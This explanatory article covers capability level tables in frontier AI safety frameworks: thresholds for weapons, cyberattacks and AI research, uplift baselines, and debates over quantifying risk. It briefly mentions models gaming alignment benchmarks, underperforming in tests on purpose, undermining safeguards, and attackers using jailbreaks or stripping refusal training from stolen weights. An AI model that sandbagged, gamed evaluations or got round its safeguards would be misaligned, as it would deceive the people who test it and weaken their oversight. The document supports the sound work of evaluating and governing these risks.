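# Capability level tables for rating the dangerous capabilities of AI models

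## What a capability level table is

In a capability level table, an AI developer lists kinds of severe harm that its models might make possible, defines one or more levels of ability for each, and states what protections a model needs once it reaches a level. The table is usually part of a longer policy document called a frontier safety framework, which also explains how the company tests its models and who decides whether to release them. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and a handful of other companies publish such tables. Most of the tables cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many also cover the automation of AI research.

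OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical row. In plain words it runs:

| Domain of harm | Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI fears | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | Give a novice real help in making a weapon of a known kind | More attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups | Guard the model against theft, and have strong protections against misuse in place before outsiders can use it |

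The domain of harm is based on a threat model, which is a specific account of who could cause harm with a model, how, and how badly. Here the threat model describes someone with basic technical training who wants to make a weapon but lacks the expertise. OpenAI uses the table only for "severe" harms, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

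OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and the line at which a model enters a level is a capability threshold. OpenAI's summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented routes. For weapons, the High threshold depends on how much the model helps a novice beyond what they could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. This gain is usually called uplift. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift, since the novice could have read the textbook, but one that can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph may give a lot.

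OpenAI's table has no column for the evidence that a rating requires, but the framework describes the tests elsewhere. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed the threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials and probing by outside experts, then check the results. Testers use the best tools they have and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would seek the same advantages. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats the result of even a thorough attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results with everything else it knows, so the rating is a judgement that no single score determines. The public learns the outcome mostly from the system card, the report that a developer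 publishes with a model.

A rating leads to a set of safeguards, which can include filters, access limits, monitoring and security against theft. Safeguards seldom remove a danger entirely, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. OpenAI's committee has to decide whether that risk is small enough to release the model.

### Why developers rate ability before harm occurs

If a company instead released a model and tightened the rules only after seeing how people misused it, the first clear evidence of a severe risk could be an engineered epidemic. OpenAI does treat past releases as evidence about existing risks, but it adds in a footnote to its framework that for new kinds of severe harm, it may need significant safeguards against events that have never happened.

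Safeguards may also be useless if they come too late. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains why. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can undo the refusal training altogether. If a developer learns of the danger only after it has published the weights or someone has stolen them, it can't switch off the copies that other people hold.

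Protections also take time to build, so writing down a threshold early helps a company plan for them. Anthropic has said that several of its teams, including security, had to increase hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of finishing one set of safeguards before the models that would need them arrived.

A threshold can be no better than its threat model. The Carnegie Endowment primer treats the AI weapons adviser as a hypothesis. It describes experiments, intended partly to test that hypothesis, in which a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices over a chat channel. If would-be attackers mostly fail because they lack materials or manual skill, a model could cross the threshold and add little danger, but the developer would still have to apply the safeguards. If attackers need less help than the threat model assumes, a model could be dangerous before it reaches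 the threshold.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment, as Karnofsky calls it, links a level to its safeguards: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place. The developer also promises to delay release, or further development, until those protections are ready.

His worked example is close to OpenAI's row. The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" has two requirements, which address the two weaknesses above. To guard against jailbreaks, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice. To guard against theft, it may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer must meet both requirements to contain the risk, and one that can meet neither should not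 even keep such a model.

Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come can sign the same commitment, because the sceptics expect it to require little beyond some testing. Testers also get a definite question to answer, which is how close a model is to the threshold.

It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and developers have two ways of allowing for error. They can leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest the threshold is near. Or they can put the burden of proof on safety and attempt a rule-out, which means showing that the model is clearly below the threshold. Some developers apply the safeguards when they cannot show this. Rule-outs get harder as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI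 research, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to be confident of this and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

A model can also meet the condition set in a table. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any domain. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already rewriting the framework.

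### Capability, propensity and risk

A High rating describes a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone tries hard to make it. The rating doesn't cover propensity, which is what the model tends to do in ordinary use, or risk, which is the chance and scale of actual harm. Risk depends on much besides the model, including who has access and what safeguards are in place, so a High rating alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous to use.

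A model that can solve a difficult step in making a pathogen has the capability, even if it refuses nearly everyone who asks and so has a low propensity to help. The risk then depends on how easily someone could break the refusals or steal the weights, and on how many people want to try. Because an attacker may be able to remove the refusals, OpenAI's row rates the capability, and its testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses.

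Google DeepMind calls its levels Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds protections. To define a level, the company traces the main ways a model could lead to a disaster and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need.

Propensity matters far more when the threat is the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument that such a model is safe, including that it cannot carry out the harm on its own (a claim about capability) and that it consistently applies human values in new situations (a claim about propensity). Claims about propensity are much harder to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do publish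 scores on alignment benchmarks, but she notes that training may simply have taught the models to game them. OpenAI leaves two such problems, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards, out of its main table and lists them as subjects for research.

The distinction between capability and risk was less clear at first. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) called its levels "risk levels" and scored each model before and after safety measures. It could release a model that scored high before those measures and medium after them. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI rates capability and separately assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It notes that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

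Other developers still mix the terms. Meta defines its risk thresholds partly by the uplift a model gives towards a particular attack and partly by whether the attack would be possible without the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of the frameworks by a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes a European code of practice that requires developers to define their tiers by capability and allows them to add propensities and risk estimates. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds beyond what other available models already pose. A model can have a dangerous capability but a small marginal risk if a rival developer has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections.

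### Where the tables came from

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to adopt one when its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) likewise require more security and care as models become more capable. At ASL-3, for instance, criminals should be unlikely to succeed in stealing a model's weights, and the theft should be expensive even for a state. Until 2024, "ASL" referred to both a class of models and the protections that class required, but it now refers only to the protections.

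The analogy is imperfect because a developer has to grade a model by what someone might do with it, while biologists can usually grade an organism by the harm it has already done to people. The grading in the early policies was rough. Karnofsky found Anthropic's first definition of a dangerous capability less specific than his own example, and OpenAI described its first thresholds as speculative.

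OpenAI published that first framework, marked "beta", on 18 December 2023. It had four levels, from low to critical, for each of four domains: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or below after safety measures, and could further develop only models rated high or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, another of the three founding documents, followed in 2024. It set thresholds and listed possible protections but, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, did not specify which protections went with which threshold. The company would decide case by case.

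The idea spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. When METR first surveyed these policies, in August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had ones detailed enough to compare. By March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with policies, and its latest edition, from December 2025, has the same number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also covers twelve. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the remaining signatories as having no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

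METR found capability thresholds, which a capability level table needs, in nine of the twelve frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, G42 (a company based in Abu Dhabi) and Magic (a start-up that builds coding models). The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none. Seven of the nine companies with thresholds commit to drawing out a model's full ability in testing. xAI and Magic do not, and they also rely more than most on benchmark scores, which can make a model look safer than it is when testers make little effort to draw out its ability.

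## How developers choose what to track and where to set a threshold

A developer first has to decide which harms to include in its table. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, notes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that the frameworks typically cover a narrow set of risks that are severe and irreversible. For each of these risks, the developer then has to set a threshold on a scale of ability that has no natural breaks.

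### Which harms get a row

OpenAI's criteria come from its April 2025 framework, which OpenAI was still using when it rated Astra. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm meets the definition given earlier (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage).
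- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with those people, using tools from around 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI deliberately set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It leaves smaller harms to its other safety work.

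Three domains meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement differs from the other two because faster research doesn't directly injure anyone. OpenAI argues that a sudden acceleration would be hard to track and might produce new dangers faster than the company could find them. It concedes that the consequences are hard to predict, so it bases its case for severity on the loss of oversight rather than on a particular disaster.

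The requirement that a risk be measurable can keep even severe dangers off the list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main table in 2025. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. These weapons are now a "Research Category", OpenAI's term for dangers that it studies but has not given thresholds. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own is also a Research Category, because OpenAI considers that threat model too immature. A danger may therefore be missing from a table because the developer can't yet test for it, rather than because the developer found it to be small.

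OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It said that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, without saying which one they fail, and that many of them need society-wide remedies. Manipulation usually works gradually, through many small exchanges, so it probably fails the requirement that harm be instant or beyond remedy. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes AI-generated misinformation among its worked cases. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that does cover harmful manipulation, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

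Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses almost the same criteria as OpenAI, which says an earlier Meta framework informed its own. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it requires a threat scenario that its testers can simulate. Under these criteria, Meta counts large-scale fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome, which OpenAI's cybersecurity row doesn't mention. Since the two companies chose different domains using nearly identical criteria, the criteria must leave a good deal to judgement.

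### The actor, the bottleneck and the ability

To set a threshold, developers start by identifying a person or group who might do harm. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that the Forum's members fully agree only on the need to measure uplift for people with little skill. Several companies also track uplift for experts, who might use a model to make something new and more harmful. A biologist with a doctorate gains little from a model that teaches laboratory basics, so a threshold for experts has to specify a more advanced ability.

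Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through a complete case in which a "lone wolf" wants to start an epidemic. The lone wolf is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti chose this actor partly because such people are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to change the result.

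The next step is to find the bottleneck, the part of the task that currently stops the actor. Righetti identifies three for his lone wolf: finding a suitable virus, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning the operation without getting caught. The experts he interviewed doubted that any single barrier blocks every attempt. Many compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and an attacker needs a path through all of them. If they are right, a model that removes one barrier may add only a little danger, while a model that removes two may add much more than twice that amount. Capability tables mostly rate one domain at a time, and within each domain developers have to decide whether to test barriers separately or together.

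Cybersecurity researchers have tried to define bottlenecks more exactly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis by Rodriguez and others that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of the attack's total resources, then measures how much AI reduces the resources needed. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, prefer to look for steps where attackers are likely to fail. They suggest that likelihood may carry over better across domains. Most attackers can also fail at a step that takes few resources.

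Once developers have identified the bottleneck, they ask what a model would have to do to remove it. Righetti describes an "AI Lab Coach", which teaches the practical skills, and an "AI Ops Coach", which helps with planning. For each, he then defines a result that testers could observe. The Lab Coach would have to raise the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points in a controlled trial, and a panel of experts would have to judge the plans made with the Ops Coach satisfactory. The Carnegie Endowment primer calls the chosen ability a tripwire. Choosing it precisely lets developers avoid applying difficult and costly protections to models that don't pose the risk.

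A novice with good advice may still lack a laboratory or materials. The Forum therefore recommends in its biosafety brief that the shared threshold for novices be used alongside other thresholds, mainly to decide when to assess further or add safeguards.

### The baseline and the wording

A threshold based on uplift needs a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for weapons and its researchers' output in 2024 for AI research. When the Forum surveyed its members in May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever else was available at the time of testing.

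Comparing models against a baseline from a fixed year helps testers notice risk that builds up gradually. Suppose each new model improves an attacker's odds by a fifth over the model before. No single release looks alarming compared with the last one, but after ten releases the odds are about six times higher. Testers who use a fixed baseline will see the whole rise. However, a fixed baseline gradually becomes outdated. Once every leading model is well past the 2021 baseline, a company can no longer use it to judge whether its own release makes matters worse, and the control group in an experiment has to do without tools that real attackers use every day. The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

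In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that, with a moving baseline, it is unclear whether "current" tools should include the company's own earlier models, only its competitors' models, or even models that competitors are expected to release soon. If companies count their rivals' upcoming models, each can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. Koessler and colleagues also warn against stating the increase as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

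Either baseline is hard to measure in biology. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted attributed this to uncertain data, conditions that vary from place to place, and laboratory work's heavy reliance on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up by doing and can't easily write down. Developers can't easily tell how much a model adds to a novice's ability when nobody knows quite what the novice could do alone.

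Finally, the developer has to put the threshold into words. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agree more on the wording than on its meaning, and all their biological thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum admits that this leaves each company to judge how much uplift is too much, and makes companies' thresholds hard to compare. For example, a reader of OpenAI's High row can tell who the novice is and which year is the baseline, but not whether doubling the novice's chances would meet the threshold.

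### Compute, capability, outcome and risk

Most tables base their thresholds on what a model can do, but a threshold can also be based on something earlier or later in the chain that leads from a model to a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind | What it measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
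| Compute | The amount of computation used in training | Easy to measure, and known early | Misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
| Capability | What the model can do | Closer to harm than compute, and easier to test than risk | Leaves out who has access and how well society can defend itself |
| Outcome | Whether the model would help bring about a defined disaster | Connects the tests to real harm | Complete and realistic scenarios are hard to write and test |
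| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | Measures what people actually care about | Estimates are still unreliable |

Compute thresholds work best as a filter. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and places extra obligations on its developer. Koessler and colleagues accept that use but oppose using compute to decide whether to release a model, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

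Meta uses outcome thresholds, which start from a disaster it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that causes mass casualties. It describes one or more threat scenarios that could lead to that disaster, lists the abilities a model would need for each scenario, and tests for them. A model reaches Meta's High level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. Meta argues that this approach will last because the disasters worth preventing change more slowly than the abilities of models. But its testers still spend much of their time measuring abilities, and someone still has to judge what counts as a substantial contribution.

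The approach is also awkward when nobody can list the possible disasters, as with the loss of human control over AI. For this risk, Meta names two failures that would come before many of the disasters: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

Risk thresholds are common in older industries. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. It considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Regulators can set such numbers because engineers have long records of how machines fail. AI developers have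 no comparable record, and the attackers they worry about can change their plans.

Capability thresholds have become the usual compromise between thresholds based on compute and thresholds based on estimated risk. The Frontier Model Forum recommends them because they track danger more closely than compute does, and a company can apply them while estimates of risk remain poor.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

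A company that sets a capability threshold, demanding strong safeguards at one level of ability and none just below it, has in effect decided how much risk it will accept. Koessler and colleagues want companies to make that decision openly. A company would first state how much risk it will tolerate, then model the ways in which AI could cause the harm, and then use the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed its limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which testers can use without having to estimate deaths for every new release.

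A toy example shows how this works. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real threat. Suppose that people make 200 attempts a year at some kind of attack, that each has a 0.01% chance of success, and that a success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is

200 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 200 deaths a year.

Suppose also that society will tolerate 400 extra expected deaths a year in return for the model's benefits, and that the model changes only the chance of success. Expected deaths can then rise from 200 to 600 a year, so the threshold is a threefold uplift. In general, the largest tolerable uplift is the total number of expected deaths society will tolerate divided by the number expected without the model.

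The trouble is the 0.01%. For an attack that has rarely or never succeeded, an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the threshold moves a long way if it is:

| Chance of success without the model | Expected deaths a year without the model | Uplift at the threshold | Chance of success at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 20 | 21 times | 0.021% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 3 times | 0.03% |
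| 0.1% | 2,000 | 1.2 times | 0.12% |

A model that triples an attacker's chances would be far below the threshold in the top row, at the threshold in the middle row, and far above it in the bottom row. Testing the model could not show which row is correct, because that depends on the attackers.

In the last column, the threshold in every row is a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of success. Most of the instability comes from expressing uplift as a ratio, which Koessler and colleagues warn against. Using an absolute rise partly solves this, because the threshold still depends on the number of attempts and deaths but no longer on the starting chance. However, a rise this small is too small to observe. A trial that could reliably distinguish 0.01% from 0.03% would need tens of thousands of people in each group, so testers have to measure performance on separate steps and infer the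 effect on the whole.

The toy example also assumes that the model affects only the chance of success. If the model also increased the number of attempts by half, to 300 a year, the threshold would fall from 3 times to 2 times. A developer that tests only how well a model helps an attacker could miss the extra attempts.

The tolerance of 400 deaths is a choice about values, and other industries offer little guidance on it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Regulators have mostly copied limits from one another, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Doing so would be even harder for AI, because scientific advances may be among its largest benefits and revenue doesn't fully reflect them. Koessler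 and colleagues conclude that regulators have the best claim to set the tolerance, and that companies should start experimenting in the meantime.

They argue that stating an acceptable level of risk lets a company use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for biology and for cyberattacks, so that it doesn't accidentally treat one more strictly than the other. The company also commits to a limit before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. They observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to a large-scale disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was. Such a threshold may be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

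Righetti estimates that if a future model crossed both his laboratory and planning thresholds, and nobody added protections, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median for the same figure was 8,000, with a range almost as wide.

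Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that crossing the two thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The number of deaths does meet it, although $100 billion is at the very bottom of what "hundreds of billions" could mean. OpenAI says how large a harm must be but gives no figure for how likely it must be. Under this definition, an epidemic that kills a million people is severe whether its yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, though a company would surely want to treat those two cases differently.

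### The dispute over numbers

The strongest advocates of quantifying risk object to how developers now use capability thresholds. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue that a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, and so can't show that they are sufficient. Testing one ability at a time may also miss dangers that arise when a model combines several abilities.

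They also object that no evidence can disprove a prediction that uses words like "significantly". If a company predicts that its model will multiply the damage from some attack by ten, and losses hardly change over the following year, reviewers know to revise the prediction. If the company had predicted a "significant" increase instead, it could go on believing its prediction despite the same result.

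Their alternative breaks each attack into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimate each quantity without AI, then ask experts how it would change if a model reached a given benchmark score. The experts make their estimates separately, discuss where they differ, and estimate again (a Delphi study). A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of yearly losses.

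The team built nine such models for different kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. No single quantity explained the increase, which supports the worry that a threshold based only on an attacker's chance of success will miss part of the danger.

These results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The study's nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks. For the rest, the team used language models in the role of experts. Where the two could be compared, they gave similar answers about probabilities, but the language models often predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed widely with each other about those quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks got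 harder. This makes it harder to set thresholds, because a threshold usually describes an ability that models don't have yet.

Defenders of qualitative wording can point to that advice. A phrase such as "meaningful assistance" doesn't require an estimate of how many attackers there are, and it lets a committee consider evidence that nobody foresaw. Numbers can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to feel pressure to produce low estimates, and they note that the uncertainty would let a company reach the result it wants and give that result "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps, so that no one person can control the total, or having regulators check the figures. Neither remedy supplies the missing data. Analysts can count the losses from cybercrime every year, but biological attacks are so rare that their scarcity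 puts an upper limit on the current risk and reveals very little about future risk.

But vague wording has the same weakness. A company that wants to release a model can decide that the uplift it found was not "significant", and outsiders will find it harder to dispute that adjective than an estimate whose assumptions they can see. Righetti has put his model online so that readers can change its assumptions. Such estimates are too uncertain to set a threshold, but their best use at present may be to help people find which assumption they disagree about and whether it would change the decision.

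Most of the researchers in this dispute want to combine the two approaches. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises supplementing risk estimates with qualitative assessments of impact. Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to inform, but not determine, where a capability threshold is set, and would rely on the estimates more as they improve.

A developer can also set a numerical threshold for the ability itself, such as Righetti's ten percentage points in a trial, and leave out the death toll. OpenAI already does this for AI research. A model meets its Critical threshold if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. People can check whether a model has reached this threshold even if they disagree about whether a fifth is the right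 fraction.

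## What the main developers' tables say

Few thresholds outside AI research contain a number. Each company describes in words who the model would help, what it would help them do, and how bad the result would be. Small differences in wording change which models reach a threshold.

### Versions and structure

OpenAI's table is the oldest of the four main ones. Its April 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

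OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised to revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, mentions a framework still in preparation, which would set out how to argue that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release. By early December OpenAI had published no new capability thresholds, so the 2025 wording still applies.

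Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are now in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, has one level each for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for AI research. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is significant but not severe, so a model can reach them earlier. The two TCLs are for weapons and misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

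A TCL is easy to confuse with Google's alert threshold, which is a warning, based on test results and expert opinion, that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. Google responds to that warning by checking how close the model is to the CCL. A model that reaches a TCL already poses a risk of its own, and Google has to judge whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a table of four thresholds that aren ranked as levels: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, separate columns list Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels only for protections already in place, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future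 models.

Version 2 of Meta's table is based on eight outcomes that the company wants to prevent: three in cybersecurity, three involving chemical or biological weapons, and two involving loss of control over AI. Together, these outcomes have twelve threat scenarios. Meta uses the same three ratings (Critical, High, and Moderate or lower) in every domain. It publishes examples of the abilities that each scenario would require, but withholds the detailed steps while it works out how to balance transparency with security.

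### Biological and chemical weapons

All four companies have a threshold for attackers who lack expertise or resources. OpenAI's High level concerns a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known agent. Anthropic's first row similarly covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, but it requires that they be able to use the weapon as well as make or obtain it. A model that guided a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent, and gave no useful help with spreading it, might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

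The two companies also use different scales of harm. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as severe harm. Anthropic's row requires a serious potential for catastrophic damage, and its policy generally reserves "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's.

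Google classifies attackers by their resources rather than their skill. A model reaches Google's CCL for weapons if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. This level could cover a trained virologist working alone with few resources, but OpenAI's High level would not, because she isn't a novice. Google's TCL covers the same kind of attacker but requires only a material risk of attacks that would cause significant harm. Both of Google's levels include radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI leaves outside its main table.

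Meta describes small cells of people with low or moderate skill who might use a model to get through complex laboratory work, or to increase the impact of an attack that would otherwise do little damage. The second scenario could apply to attackers who already have an agent and need no help making one.

Tables that consider the same kind of attacker may still use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta, which requires that a harm be new, leaves general-purpose AI out of its comparison. For new weapons, however, Anthropic's baseline includes the best AI models of 2023. A model no better than those would add nothing by Anthropic's measure but could still add something by Google's.

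The companies differ further over what experts might do. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches this level if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete all the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. In this second case the agent doesn't have to be new, so a model that could run a laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen by itself would be Critical.

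Anthropic rewrote its row on new weapons in May 2026 to match its threat model more closely. The row now describes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. Without AI, or with only 2023 models, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist throughout the process, from designing the agent to spreading it. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

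OpenAI's condition is therefore about enabling an expert, while Anthropic's is about replacing one. A model might make a leading specialist far more productive but be useless to anyone who can't already do most of the work. If it led to a dangerous new agent, it could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold but probably not Anthropic's, since a team using it would still need the specialist. Anthropic's wording is suitable if scarce expertise is the main barrier. If such experts are already willing to help and only lack time, a developer using OpenAI's wording would catch the danger sooner.

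Meta has a category between helping novices make known weapons and helping experts make new ones. It covers a model that helps a well-resourced, highly skilled group produce a known high-impact agent in quantity, or upgrade a weaker agent until it matches one. OpenAI's table has no clear place for this case, because its High level covers help for novices and its Critical level requires either a new agent or a process that runs without people. However, a model this capable would probably help novices as well.

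Chemical weapons get less separate attention than these row titles suggest. OpenAI groups them with biological weapons in one domain and prioritizes biological tests, since biological attacks could be worse. It uses those tests as indicators for the whole domain. This saves work, but a model that is unusually strong in chemistry and ordinary in biology could get too low a rating.

### Cyberattacks

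OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by how much of an attack a model can carry out and how well protected the target is, without specifying an attacker or a baseline year. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale. It could do this by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations.

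The Critical level again has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model can, without human help, find zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI fears that one person could then hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

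OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and it took about seven months to get from that level to the higher one. OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities closely follows the condition about zero-days. In expert-led tests, Astra combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and, separately, to give an ordinary user full control of an operating system. The threshold requires success against "many" systems but doesn't specify a number, so OpenAI had to judge whether these results and the benchmark scores were enough.

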